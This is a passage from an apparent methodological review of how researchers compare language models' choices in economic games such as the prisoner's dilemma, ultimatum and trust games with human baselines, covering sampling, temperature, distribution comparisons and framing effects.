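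Payoffs also help in choosing a human comparison for the models that seem less cooperative than people. In Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, T is 300, R is 200, P is 100 and S is zero, so K is 0.33. The California game with R = 4 has the same K, and 34% of the students cooperated in it. The reasoning model o1 cooperated 16% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 3%, both well below those students and below the lowest rate in any of the eight newer games. GPT-4o, at 95%, was above the human rates in all of these games. The finding that some models cooperate less than people and others more therefore does not depend on the 37%.

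### Classrooms and imaginary money

MobLab's sample is very large but less varied than its size suggests. It covers 15,236 sessions in 59 countries, with 57% of the sessions in the United States, 10% in Canada and 8% in Poland. Most players were college or high school students.

The MobLab players cooperated surprisingly often for students facing such payoffs, given that only 28% of the Nottingham students cooperated in the two similar games. One likely reason is that the MobLab figure comes from the first of five rounds, when cooperating can still bring benefits later on. Another is that the players were probably classmates, who would meet again after the game. Money may be a third reason.

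When Mei and colleagues describe the MobLab data, they do not say whether anyone paid the players. Tens of thousands of students almost certainly did not receive 300 or 400 dollars a round, so the dollars were presumably points, though players may also have received some smaller reward. The students in California, by contrast, took home about 11 dollars on average, and a wrong guess about a partner cost them real money.

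People may be more generous when it costs them nothing. If so, MobLab's 45% overstates how generous people are when they can lose money, and GPT-4's lead over paid people is larger than it looks. But GPT-4 had nothing to lose either, so unpaid players may be the fairer comparison for it. Comparing it with them tests whether it answers a hypothetical question as people would. Paid players are the right comparison for judging whether its answer resembles what people do when money is at stake.

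The evidence on how much the money matters is mixed. Gächter and colleagues cite experiments in which larger stakes made little difference to cooperation and trust. But in the Indian villages that supplied Polachek and colleagues' human offers, the average ultimatum offer fell from 24% to 12% as the amount to be split rose a thousandfold.

The effect of a sample's make-up can also depend on the payoffs. Mengel found that women cooperated more than the average man when cooperating carried little risk and less when it carried a lot, with no difference overall. In the MobLab game, the risk index is 1, the highest it can be without negative payoffs, so a class with more women might cooperate less. In California, students who scored 100 points higher on the SAT, the American college entrance test, were almost 3 percentage points more likely to cooperate, although they expected less cooperation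 from others. A selective university could therefore produce a different baseline from an ordinary one.

### Gifts, offers and trust

The human figures for sharing money also vary. Affonso puts typical gifts in dictator games at 20% to 30% of the sum, and takes averages from two large meta-analyses, one of ultimatum games by Oosterbeek and colleagues and one of trust games by Johnson and Mislin. The table compares the dictator and trust game figures with MobLab's.

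| | Typical or average in other experiments | MobLab players | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator: share given | 20–30% | 26% | 35% | 50% |
| Trust game: share sent | about 50% | 44% | 36% | 46% |
| Trust game: share of the tripled sum returned | about 37% | 39% | 75% | 59% |

The two human columns show similar results for dictators and receivers, so the finding that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more generous in those roles is fairly secure. The columns differ more for investors. GPT-4 sent slightly more than MobLab's players but slightly less than the average investor in the trust experiments, so whether it counts as more trusting than people depends on which human results are used.

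The later chatbots that Xie and colleagues tested also all sent around half, which is more than MobLab's players sent but typical of investors in the trust experiments.

In the ultimatum game, whether a model looks generous or stingy can depend on the baseline. Offers averaged 40% across the 37 studies in Oosterbeek and colleagues' meta-analysis, while the Indian villagers offered 17% on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o offered between 34% and 38% in Polachek and colleagues' test, about twice as much as the villagers but less than the average in the meta-analysis. Of the four models that always offered more than the villagers, only GPT-5.1 also offered more than 40%.

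In this case, the villagers are the better comparison. They and the models received instructions that recommended low offers, while most people in the 37 studies presumably did not. The meta-analysis covers more people, but it doesn't show what they would have offered after reading such advice.

### First rounds, last rounds and averages

A human baseline from a one-shot game is the wrong comparison for a model that played a repeated game, even if the baseline is otherwise perfect. Affonso reports cooperation rates for each of the ten rounds, and they differ so much that a researcher could get almost any result by choosing which round to use.

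| | Round 1 | All rounds | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 71.5% | 56.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 53.7% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 56.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 35.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

Compared with the human cooperation rate of 37%, Gemini 3 Pro's rate is 50 points higher in the first round, 19 points higher overall and 37 points lower in the last round. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks more cooperative than people in the first round, about the same overall and less cooperative in the last round. Only models at the extremes, such as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano, stay above or below the human rate on all three measures.

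The first round of a repeated game resembles a one-shot game in that no rounds come before it, but a selfish player may cooperate because of the rounds that follow. Suppose some MobLab players cooperate until their partner defects and then defect in every remaining round, while all the others always defect. Against a partner of the first kind, a selfish player who starts by defecting gets 700 dollars and then 300 in each of the four later rounds, or 1,900 in total. If he cooperates for four rounds and defects in the fifth, he gets 4 × 400 + 700, or 2,300.

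Against a partner who always defects, he gets $1,500 by defecting throughout and $1,200 by cooperating once and then giving up. Cooperating first gains him $400 with the other kind of partner and loses him $300 with this one. He can expect to earn more by cooperating first if he thinks more than three in seven partners, about 43%, are of the other kind. In a single round, defecting earns him more whatever he believes about his partner.

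Gemini 3 Pro appears to treat early cooperation in much the same way. It still cooperated 54.1% of the time in round 9 but never in round 10, when nobody could punish it for defecting. Affonso reports that the reasoning text of the Gemini 3 models also changed, with frequent mentions of trust and reputation until round 9 and more of defecting in round 10. The first-round rate of 86.9% is therefore probably much higher than Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate would be in a one-shot game with the same prompt.

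No rounds follow the last one, as in a one-shot game, but the players have already played nine rounds together and may want to reward or punish each other. This history makes a clear difference to how people play. According to Affonso, people typically cooperate between 10% and 20% of the time in the final round of such games, about half the usual one-shot rate or less. This final-round rate is also the right comparison for the last column of the table. By that comparison, Gemini 3 Pro's zero is 10 to 20 points below people instead of 37, and Opus 4.6's lead over people grows from 20 points to between 37 and 47.

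A model's partners influence every round except the first. Opus 4.6's cooperation rate fell from 100% in round 1 to 70.8% in round 2, most likely because some of the scripted strategies it played against start by defecting, and Opus rarely cooperates after a partner defects. Its final-round rate would probably be different with more cooperative partners.

The average over all rounds mixes these effects in proportions that depend on the design. In a longer game, Gemini 3 Pro's average would probably rise just because the last round would count for less. Affonso's figures for each round also combine prisoner's dilemmas with public goods games and several others, so the 37% can't be the right baseline for all of them.

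A comparison by Charness and colleagues suggests that researchers can't correct for repetition by subtracting a standard amount. They set their results beside those of a repeated prisoner's dilemma that Dal Bó and Fréchette published in 2011. When K was about 0.4, people in that experiment cooperated 59% of the time if each round had a three-in-four chance of leading to another, but only 18% if the chance was one in two. In the one-shot California game with the nearest K, 34% of the students cooperated, which is less than under the first form of repetition and more than under the second.

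The opposite mismatch can also occur. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a collection of behavioural-science tasks for models, includes the MobLab game with the same four payoffs, but its prompt mentions no later rounds, so a model's answer is a one-shot choice. MobLab's 45% comes from the opening move of a five-round game, and comparing the model's answers with it would make the model look less cooperative than it should.

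### Broad averages and matched games

There is a reasonable case for broad baselines. Many people want to know whether models are more cooperative than people in general, and the behaviour of 86 students in one Californian classroom experiment doesn't show that. A large pool of people or games evens out the peculiarities of any single experiment and gives a much more precise estimate. MobLab's 45% has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, compared with about 5 for each of the four California games.

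Of the two broad baselines, MobLab's rate is the better one for a test of GPT-4. It comes from tens of thousands of people who played one game, and Mei and colleagues gave the models the same game with the same instructions. The 37% comes from many games with different payoffs, so it doesn't match any particular game, even if its standard error is small. MobLab's rate still has limitations, because its players were mostly students and the game had five rounds.

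Broad human averages work well enough as a baseline when the gap is as large as GPT-4's. But differences in payoffs and players can produce gaps of 10 or 20 points among humans, so to interpret a gap of that size, a researcher needs human data matched on both.

A convincing test would give people and models the same instructions for the same one-shot games and collect a single choice from each person. The human players should include students and a broader sample of adults, and randomly assigning them to play for real or imaginary money would show how much payment matters. The payoffs should vary too. The four games that Charness and colleagues used would be a good start, because their instructions are public and the human results already exist.

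Comparing models with people across several payoffs would reveal more than measuring the gap between them in a single game. People's cooperation rose by 37 points between the California games with R = 3 and R = 6. A model that cooperated 90% of the time in all four games would show no response to the reward, which strongly affects people, while one whose cooperation rose from 40% to 77% would respond as people do, but from a higher starting point. In the R = 6 game alone, the two models would be only 13 points apart.

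Such a test would need more people than most existing studies used. Detecting a ten-point gap with 80% probability when rates are near 50% requires about 400 people and 400 independent model answers per game, even before allowing for differences between prompts. Charness and colleagues had fewer than 100 people per game, and Gächter and colleagues had about 200 in their largest experiment. Cera Palatsi and colleagues came closest to this design because their three small models faced the same 121 payoff combinations as the visitors to the Barcelona festival, but those visitors played several games in a row.

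## What repeated answers from one model can show

A researcher can collect 400 answers from a model in an afternoon, for a small fraction of what it costs to recruit 400 people. Each session starts without any record of the others, so the answers are independent in one sense, but they all come from the same program. They can show precisely how that program responds to one prompt, and they give much less information about anything else.

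### Variation between people and within a model

Suppose 65 of 100 people cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Perhaps 65 would always cooperate in this game and 35 never would, or perhaps each person has a 65% chance of cooperating. We can't tell which from one choice per person, but in both cases we can use the 100 choices to estimate the cooperation rate of the population those people came from.

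Suppose a chat model cooperates in 65 of 100 draws from one prompt. If it answers with a single letter, it computes the same probability for the cooperative letter in every session, so the 100 draws only estimate that probability. Researchers who can see the probabilities, as Aher and colleagues could in their ultimatum game, don't need to draw answers.

Mei and colleagues note that most of their human players contributed one observation each, so the human variation is between subjects. The chatbot's variation is within one subject, and may resemble what a single person would show if asked the same question repeatedly. They therefore write that, by itself, "the fact that the distributions differ is not informative."

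Asking a model the same question 100 times is not exactly like asking one person 100 times, because the person remembers the earlier answers and may try to be consistent or get bored. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, argues that models are neither individual participants nor populations, so researchers can't use the statistics designed for either without adapting them. Answers from fresh sessions may be independent once the model and prompt are fixed, but counting them as separate participants exaggerates the sample size.

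### What the margin of error leaves out

If 65 of 100 choices are cooperative, the standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 100), or about 4.8 percentage points, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 74%. The calculation is the same for people and models, but the interval is an estimate of the whole population's cooperation rate when the choices come from 100 randomly sampled people, and of the rate across unlimited answers from the same version, with the same prompt and settings, when they come from a model.

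The interval doesn't measure how the model would respond to other wordings, or how its next version or other companies' models would respond. With 4,000 draws, the margin would shrink to about 1.5 points either way, but the researcher would still not know any of these things.

GPT-4's offers in the ultimatum game show that a narrow interval can mislead. It offered exactly half in all 30 sessions that Mei and colleagues ran, so the standard error was zero. But when Polachek and colleagues used instructions that recommended low offers, GPT-4 offered 23% on average. Even for the original prompt, 30 identical answers don't prove that GPT-4 would never offer anything else. If it made a different offer 9% of the time, about 6% of such experiments would still produce 30 equal splits.

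Researchers can still use repeated draws to answer narrower questions. If GPT-4 cooperated in 55 of 60 first rounds, the 95% interval for its rate is about 82% to 96%, so chance variation between draws can't explain why its rate is higher than the human rate of 45%. Repeated draws also suit experiments on a single model, such as Li and Shirado's test of longer reasoning in GPT-4o, because the researcher can change one thing and keep the rest the same.

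### How much 150 draws are worth

Most readers want to know how a model plays the prisoner's dilemma in general, and not just under one set of instructions. Suppose a researcher could write a great many reasonable versions of the instructions, and wants the model's average cooperation rate over all of them. Answers to the same version tend to be alike, so each additional one adds less information. Survey statisticians handle this problem with a formula for the effective sample size:

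effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here n is the total number of draws, m is the number of draws per wording, and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same wording. ρ is 0 if the wording makes no difference, and 1 if the model always gives the same answer to a particular wording but its answers vary between wordings.

With 150 draws from one wording and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 150 / (1 + 149 × 0.5), or about 2. The 150 draws carry about as much information about wordings in general as two draws that each use a different, randomly chosen wording.

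| How the researcher spends 150 draws | Effective size if ρ = 0.5 | Effective size if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 150 draws | 2 | 9 |
| 15 wordings, 10 draws each | 27 | 79 |
| 50 wordings, 3 draws each | 75 | 125 |
| 150 wordings, 1 draw each | 150 | 150 |

With a single wording, the effective size cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many answers the researcher collects. At ρ = 0.5 that limit is 2, and ten draws are already equivalent to 1.8 independent observations, so the other 140 add almost nothing.

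A correlation of 0.5 is high but not absurd. For a choice between two options, ρ is the variance of the cooperation rate across wordings divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average rate. If p is 65%, a correlation of 0.5 means that the rates for different wordings have a standard deviation of 34 points, and a correlation of 0.1 means a standard deviation of 15 points. Bin Tareaf found a 58-point change on reversing two options, which corresponds to a correlation between 0.34 and 0.41 if those two orders are the only wordings considered.

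A study with only one wording can't provide an estimate of ρ, so there is no way to tell how much uncertainty it has missed. Phelps and Russell avoided part of this problem by randomly varying capitalization and similar details, but these are only a small part of how instructions can differ.

### Choosing the unit of analysis

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) distinguishes a single response from the smallest unit that the researcher samples or changes independently. That unit is the prompt in a study of prompt variations and the model in a comparison of several models. Treating responses as independent participants is pseudoreplication, a mistake also known in biology and psychology.

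The simplest remedy is to average the draws for each wording and treat the averages as the data. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, cites Miller's similar recommendation to calculate standard errors from the average score on each question, because repeated answers to one question aren't independent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases and every answer to any of them as one unit. In one of its measurements, counting each row of data separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold. This error is easy to miss because the estimate stays the same and only the interval gets narrower.

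Once each model's cooperation rate is reasonably precise, drawing more answers adds little support for claims about models in general. In all four of Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma comparisons, the reasoning model cooperated less than its chat counterpart. Each rate came from 100 draws, but the comparisons provide only four observations for a claim about reasoning models in general. If reasoning had no consistent effect and each pair were equally likely to differ in either direction, all four would differ in the same direction one time in eight.

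All five chatbots that Xie and colleagues tested cooperated more than people. If each had an independent 50% chance of exceeding the human rate, all five would exceed it about 3% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence a little, because developers train their models on overlapping text with similar methods.

Lin recommends treating results from fewer than five models as describing only those models. *GYROval* warns that with 11 to 20 models, tests meant to give false alarms 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time. Affonso's 25 models are a better basis for general claims, but they come from only seven developers, so a claim about the developer's effect is based on seven groups.

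### What temperature does to the rate

The temperature setting also affects what a cooperation rate means. If a model chooses between two one-word answers and cooperates with probability p at temperature 1, then at temperature T it cooperates with probability

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)).

For p = 0.65 and T = 0.5, the rate is 0.4225 / (0.4225 + 0.1225), or about 78%. At temperature 0, the software always picks the likelier answer, so the rate is 100%.

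| Rate at temperature 1 | At 0.7 | At 0.5 | At 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 43% | 40% | 0% |
| 55% | 57% | 60% | 100% |
| 65% | 71% | 78% | 100% |
| 92% | 97% | 99% | 100% |

Lowering the temperature pushes every rate away from 50%. Models with rates of 45% and 55% at temperature 1 are 100 points apart at temperature 0, while models with rates of 55% and 65% become indistinguishable.

In games with more options, temperature affects both the average and the spread. Suppose that at temperature 1, a model playing the dictator gives 50 dollars with probability 50%, 30 dollars with probability 30% and nothing with probability 20%. Its average gift is 34 dollars. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become about 66%, 24% and 11%, and the average rises to 40 dollars. At temperature 0, the model always gives 50 dollars, so a researcher who tested only that setting might conclude that it has no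 selfish tendency.

Mei and colleagues used OpenAI's default temperature of 1, which is a sensible choice for describing the model. But people have no temperature setting, so there is no particular reason to use 1 when comparing the model with them. A company that runs the same model at a lower temperature may see more extreme behaviour than the published rate suggests. Rates from studies that used different temperatures also aren't directly comparable. A model that cooperates 65% of the time at 1 would cooperate 71% of the time at 0.7.

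The formula applies only when the choice is the first thing the model writes. If the model reasons first, the temperature affects every word of the reasoning, so researchers have to measure its effect on the final choice. At temperature 0, all the answers to one wording should be identical, so 100 draws count as one observation about wordings in general. Lin notes that answers can still vary in practice, because of rounding differences in the hardware or because the provider has changed the model without notice.

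### A Turing test made of game choices

Mei and colleagues tested whether a model's choices could pass for human, using a method loosely based on Alan Turing's imitation game. For each game, they randomly picked one of the model's choices and one human choice, then looked up how common each was among the human players. The more common choice counted as the more human one, and equally common choices counted as a tie. They repeated this 10,000 times, and also compared human choices with each other as a benchmark.

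| | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random person | 39.5% | 21.1% | 39.5% |
| GPT-4 | 45.2% | 23.5% | 31.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 30.0% | 24.7% | 45.3% |

On average across the games, GPT-4 did better than a random person and GPT-3.5 did worse. This is the basis for saying that GPT-4 passed the test and GPT-3.5 failed it.

The test's weakness is that it rewards typical choices, which many people don't make. Suppose 50% of people choose A, 30% choose B and 20% choose C. A machine that always chooses A would tie with the people who also choose A and beat everyone else, so it would win half its contests. A randomly chosen person would win only 31% of contests against another. A person who always chose C would tie 20% of contests and lose the rest, and so would score as less human than the machine.

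In the ultimatum game, GPT-4 always offered half, which was also the most common human offer. It won 66.1% of the contests, tied 33.9% and lost none. In the prisoner's dilemma, where most people defected, it won only 3.8% and lost 50.3%. A program that always defected would have won 45.1% of those contests and tied the rest. GPT-4's poor result in this game therefore only reflects its high cooperation rate.

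In a footnote, Mei and colleagues describe an alternative in which the judge also knows how often the machine makes each choice. In the example with A, B and C, the machine always chooses A and people choose it half the time, so an A is twice as likely to have come from the machine. The judge would identify the machine every time, so the machine would always lose. The judge would also mistake a person who chose A for the machine, but would recognize anyone who chose B or C as human.

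Mei and colleagues preferred their own version because Turing's interrogator had no prior knowledge of the machine's habits, which is a fair reading of Turing. But the footnoted test is better for deciding whether a model's answers could replace a human sample, because a model can pass it only by making each choice about as often as people do.

### Comparing whole distributions

If half the people in a dictator game give 50 dollars and half give nothing, the average gift is 25 dollars. A model that always gives 25 dollars would match that average even though no person gave that amount. Mei and colleagues found that the distribution of human choices usually had several peaks and that the models covered only some of them. Neither model ever returned nothing as the receiver in the trust game or contributed nothing in the public goods game, although a significant share of people made each of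 these choices.

Xie and colleagues recognised that the Turing-style test can't capture the full range of human behaviour, and added the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average amount by which choices would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. If half of people give nothing and half give 50 dollars, while a model always gives 50 dollars, half of the model's gifts would have to change by 50 dollars, so the distance is 25 dollars.

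| | Contests won in the Turing-style test | Distance from the human distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.4% | 22.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 41.6% | 20.5 |
| GPT-4o | 40.6% | 24.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.3% | 20.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 29.9% | 22.2 |

Llama won the most contests and Gemini the fewest, yet they were almost equally far from the human distribution. Llama and Mistral were only 4.5 apart. Of all the versions tested, the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 came closest to people, probably because its choices were more varied, but a large gap remained. In most games, the later GPT-4 snapshot made less varied choices than the older ones.

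These distances show that repeated answers from one of these models can't replace a sample of people. They don't show that a model is unlike a person, because they compare variation within a model with variation between people. Someone who always splits money equally would be exactly as far from the human distribution of gifts as GPT-4 is.

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the cooperation rate describes the whole distribution of choices, so comparing distributions adds nothing. A match with the human rate can still be an accident. If Li and Shirado's eight models each supplied an equal share of the choices, the pooled cooperation rate would be 51%, well within the human range, even though four of the models cooperated at least 95% of the time and the other four at most 16%.

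### A game where the spread was wrong in both directions

Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, compared distributions of answers in a game with ten options. Two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they request. A player who asks for one shekel less than the other gets 20 extra. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. The choice indicates how many steps ahead a player thinks, so the game tests strategy rather than kindness.

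The researchers ran 1,000 fresh sessions with each of eight models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus, and compared them with 108 people from the original experiment. People typically chose 17. The more advanced models, except GPT-3.5, mostly chose 19 or 20. All eight models' distributions of choices differed from the human one (p < 0.001).

With 1,000 draws per model, even a modest difference would be detectable, so a low probability like this doesn't mean that the difference is large. The size of the gap is more persuasive, because the typical model choice was two or three steps from the typical human one. The researchers set the temperature to 0.5, which would normally narrow the spread of answers, but got about the same results at 1.

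GPT-3.5 was the exception, because its choices varied more than people's did. Some of that variety seems to have come from mistakes. When the researchers asked for explanations, GPT-3.5 often justified 12, 15 or 16 as the highest request that guaranteed a profit, when the correct answer is 20. A model's explanation may not reflect how it chose, but a model that misreads the rules in different ways can produce about as much variety as people, whose choices differ at least partly because of their beliefs and strategies. A wide spread therefore isn't enough to show that a model's choices vary for the same reasons people's do.

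Adding real people's demographic details to the prompt did not make the models' answers more diverse or more humanlike. Only a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further on the original human answers produced a distribution they could not distinguish from people's. They had no evidence that it would do so in a new game. They recommend always comparing full distributions, not only averages.

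*Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) tried another way of adding variety. Because simulated participants from one model all share the same knowledge, it drew each participant in a word-generation task from a randomly chosen model. Mixing models makes sense, but it provides only as many independent sources as there are models, far fewer than the number of people in a typical experiment. The study concludes that models remain hard to use as substitutes for people when individual differences matter.

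### How many people a model is worth

Researchers who want to use a model's repeated answers in place of people need to know how many to collect. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, offer a method. They start with survey questions that many people have already answered, and have the model answer each one repeatedly while playing people with different backgrounds. For each question, they build a confidence interval from the first few answers, widen it by a fixed factor, and check whether it contains the human result. As they add answers, the intervals narrow around the model's average and begin to miss the human result. They estimate how many real people the model is worth by taking the largest number of answers that still gives reliable intervals and dividing it by the square of the widening factor.

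On questions about social and political opinions, GPT-4o's answers were about as informative as answers from 58 people, the highest figure among the eight models. On school mathematics questions, where the models had to reproduce students' right and wrong answers, every model's figure was about 20 people or fewer. The numbers clearly depend on the subject, and Huang and colleagues did not test economic games.

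Suppose GPT-3.5's true cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma is 65% and the human rate is 37%. An ordinary 95% interval centred on 65% excludes 37% after about 11 draws. Drawing more answers reduces the random error but not the difference between the model and people, so a researcher using the model to estimate the human rate would become more confident in the wrong number.

### When the narrow spread is the finding

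A narrow distribution of answers is a defect when a model is used to simulate a population. But many people care about the model itself because they will have to deal with it. One chatbot serves huge numbers of people, so the lack of variety that worried Mei and colleagues matters. They also saw an advantage in this consistency, because it makes the model more predictable.

Repeated draws are the right data for estimating what a company's customers will experience when it uses one version of a model with one set of instructions. The customers all face the same probabilities, so a sample of draws under those instructions can estimate those probabilities without treating each draw as a separate person.

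The same dependence also creates a risk that a human workforce doesn't have. Suppose 1,000 customers each deal with a different person, and each person independently has a 45% chance of cooperating. The number who cooperate will typically be within about 16 of 450. Now suppose one model serves all 1,000 customers, and its cooperation rate has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across reasonable sets of instructions. A company that picks one set without testing it should expect the number to be off by about 150, nearly ten times as much, because the wording affects every conversation.

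A model whose answers vary little under one prompt may answer differently under another. As the responder in the ultimatum game, GPT-4 usually set its minimum acceptable offer at 1 dollar when Mei and colleagues told it to act as a mathematician, and at 50 dollars when they told it to act as a legislator.

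## How wording, question order and familiar games change the rate

GPT-4's usual minimum offer was $1 or $50 depending on the job Mei and colleagues assigned it, so each amount reflects the prompt as well as the model. Cooperation rates can depend just as heavily on the prompt. In *Homo-Silicus*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2024) gave three models the same prisoner's dilemma at three stakes, in four orders and in two wordings.

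They were repeating a 2016 experiment by Yamagishi and colleagues, in which 162 Japanese students each played 30 one-shot games without learning any results between games. A player held 100, 200 or 400 yen and either kept the money or sent it to a stranger, who received double. With x yen at stake, T is 3x, R is 2x, P is x and S is zero. The students cooperated much less when the stake was higher.

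Polachek and colleagues simulated 400 students for each model and each wording. The prompt told the model to imagine being a Japanese college student in a study of decision-making, listed the four possible outcomes, and asked for A (send) or B (keep) without an explanation. Each simulated student played three games in one session, one at each stake, with a new stranger every time. The first wording described sending or keeping the money, and the second called the same two actions Strategy A and Strategy B.

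| Cooperation rate | 100 yen | 200 yen | 400 yen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, first wording | 52.7% | 59.6% | 63.7% |
| GPT-3.5, second wording | 49.2% | 58.3% | 46.7% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, first wording | 56.9% | 60.4% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, second wording | 55.8% | 57.5% | 59.9% |
| GPT-4, first wording | 8.4% | 8.8% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4, second wording | 0% | 0% | 0% |

One of these figures includes a correction for an apparent misprint in the appendix. For GPT-3.5 at 200 yen in the second wording, the appendix gives a rate of 79.8% but lists 217 cooperative answers out of 372, which is 58.3%. The total should probably be 272, since 217 is 79.8% of 272.

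### The first game in the session

At 100 yen, GPT-3.5 and Gemini cooperated about as often as the students. Unlike the students, they appeared to cooperate more as the stake rose, mostly because of the order of the games. All three models cooperated most in the first game and least in the last, whatever the stakes. In the published version, *Homo-silicus* (2025), Polachek, Romano and Tonguc report that GPT-3.5's cooperation rate fell from 75–85% in the first game to 20–30% in the third, in all four orders.

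The study used four of the six possible orders of the three stakes. The 100-yen game came first in two of them and last in the other two, while the 400-yen game came second in two, first in one and last in one. If GPT-3.5 cooperated 80% of the time in first games and 25% in third games, it must have cooperated about 71% of the time in second games to average 59% overall. Order alone would then produce rates of 53% at 100 yen and 62% at 400 yen, very close to the measured 53% and 64%. GPT-3.5 may therefore have ignored the stakes almost completely.

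The 59% average also underestimates GPT-3.5's one-shot cooperation. Only the first game in a session is comparable to a one-shot game, and there GPT-3.5 cooperated 75–85% of the time, consistent with the 77% that Mei and colleagues found. Its three-game average is close to the students' rate at the lowest stake only because it defected so often in the last game.

Game order affects people too. Gächter and colleagues' players cooperated less in later games, though the drop was much smaller than for language models. Yamagishi and colleagues found that stakes changed cooperation only when the same people played for several different stakes. Rates were about the same when different people played for each stake. They called this pattern moral bargain-hunting, because people who could compare the games cooperated more when it cost them less money.

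### A small rewording

The 2024 paper describes GPT-3.5 as highly sensitive to the rewording, but the published version calls it only "somewhat sensitive", which fits the numbers better. With the misprint corrected, GPT-3.5's overall cooperation rate fell from 59% to 51%, mostly because of a 17-point drop at 400 yen. Gemini's rate fell by about 3 points. GPT-4 cooperated in 95 of 1,157 valid answers with the first wording and in none of 1,189 with the second.

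The researchers added DeepSeek-R1 for the published version, and it defected almost every time in both wordings. So a model can be insensitive to wording and still behave very differently from people.

Small cues have changed models' choices in other games too. GPT-3.5 gave significantly more as dictator when Mei and colleagues asked it to explain its decision or mentioned a game host who handed over the money. GPT-4 demanded more as the ultimatum responder when the prompt stated the proposer's gender, whether male or female. Within a session, GPT-3.5 also made higher ultimatum offers after playing the responder, and both models invested more in the trust game after playing the receiver. Mei and colleagues call these tests far from systematic, and they did not run the same variations on people.

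In *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, Lorè and Heydari (2024) set four games in contexts such as diplomacy and casual friendship. GPT-3.5's choices depended strongly on the context, while GPT-4's depended more on the structure of the game.

Some results have been more stable. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rewrote their public goods game as a community project, Llama 3.3 70B still contributed heavily and o1-mini much less, but they ran the new version only once. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) also report in *Playing repeated games with large language models* that their main patterns persisted across robustness checks, though their games were repeated rather than one-shot.

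### Framing effects in models and people

To judge whether models are unusually sensitive, researchers need to know how people respond to the same changes. Engel, Grossmann and Ockenfels (2024) make one such comparison in *Integrating Machine Behavior into Human Subject Experiments*. They built alter_ego, a free toolkit for running economic experiments with language models, and preregistered their tests of framing, the way a prompt describes a choice.

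In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earned 20 cents if both cooperated and 8 cents if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 28 cents and the cooperator got nothing. Two copies of the same model played ten rounds, taking turns within each round, and 200 pairs played under each description of the game. The neutral description said that the model was together with another participant. The others said that the two had a joint enemy or that they were competing in a market. The human figures come from an earlier one-shot experiment with the same payoffs and descriptions.

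| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.0% | 99.5% | 74.3% |
| Joint enemy | 86.0% | 75.6% | 76.8% |
| Competition | 76.6% | 41.2% | 57.3% |
| Drop from neutral to competition | 20 points | 58 points | 17 points |

Describing the game as competitive changed GPT-3.5's cooperation rate about as much as it changed people's, and GPT-4's more than three times as much. GPT-4 cooperated far more than people in the neutral version and less than people in the competitive one, so a researcher who used only one version could have concluded that GPT-4 is more cooperative than people or less, depending on the version.

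The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the models' figures cover ten rounds and an early defection can provoke later ones. In the first round, GPT-4 cooperated more than 90% of the time in the neutral version and between 50% and 70% of the time in the competitive one. That drop of at least 20 points, and probably nearer 40, is still larger than the human drop.

The competitive description also changed what cooperation meant. In that prompt, players who both cooperated would successfully exploit customers and share a monopoly profit, so someone who cares about customers has a good reason to defect. Engel and colleagues tested seven other descriptions, two of which help check this explanation. In one, two firms could agree on a high price for a government contract, and GPT-4 cooperated about 37% of the time. In the other, two countries could invade each other or keep the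 peace. The published averages imply that GPT-4 cooperated about 99% of the time there, so conflict alone did not make it defect. It may have defected in the business descriptions because cooperating meant fixing prices.

This explanation fits GPT-3.5 less well, because its rate in the war game works out at about 55%, lower than in the market competition. Still, a player who responds to a change in what the choice means, rather than just in how it is phrased, isn't being inconsistent.

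Framing effects also depended on the partner. When GPT-4 moved first against a human, the enemy description raised its cooperation by about 16 points instead of lowering it, and the competition description made no clear difference. The human players' choices did not change significantly with the description. Engel and colleagues had predicted that the neutral version would produce the most cooperation here too, but the data did not support this prediction.

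Human cooperation rates depend on wording too, so these results don't justify dismissing models for the same dependence. They do mean that a human baseline is a fair comparison only if people read the same description as the model.

### Why GPT-4 gave opposite results

GPT-4's cooperation rates in these studies are almost as far apart as possible.

| | Mei and colleagues | Engel and colleagues, neutral version | Polachek and colleagues |
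|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's cooperation | 92% | 99.5% | 8% and 0% |
| Role in the prompt | Helpful assistant | Participant in an experiment | Japanese college student |
| Partner | Same player for five rounds | Another AI for ten rounds | A new stranger in each game |
| Required reply | Text containing a choice | The option only | One letter |
| K-index of the payoffs | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.33 |

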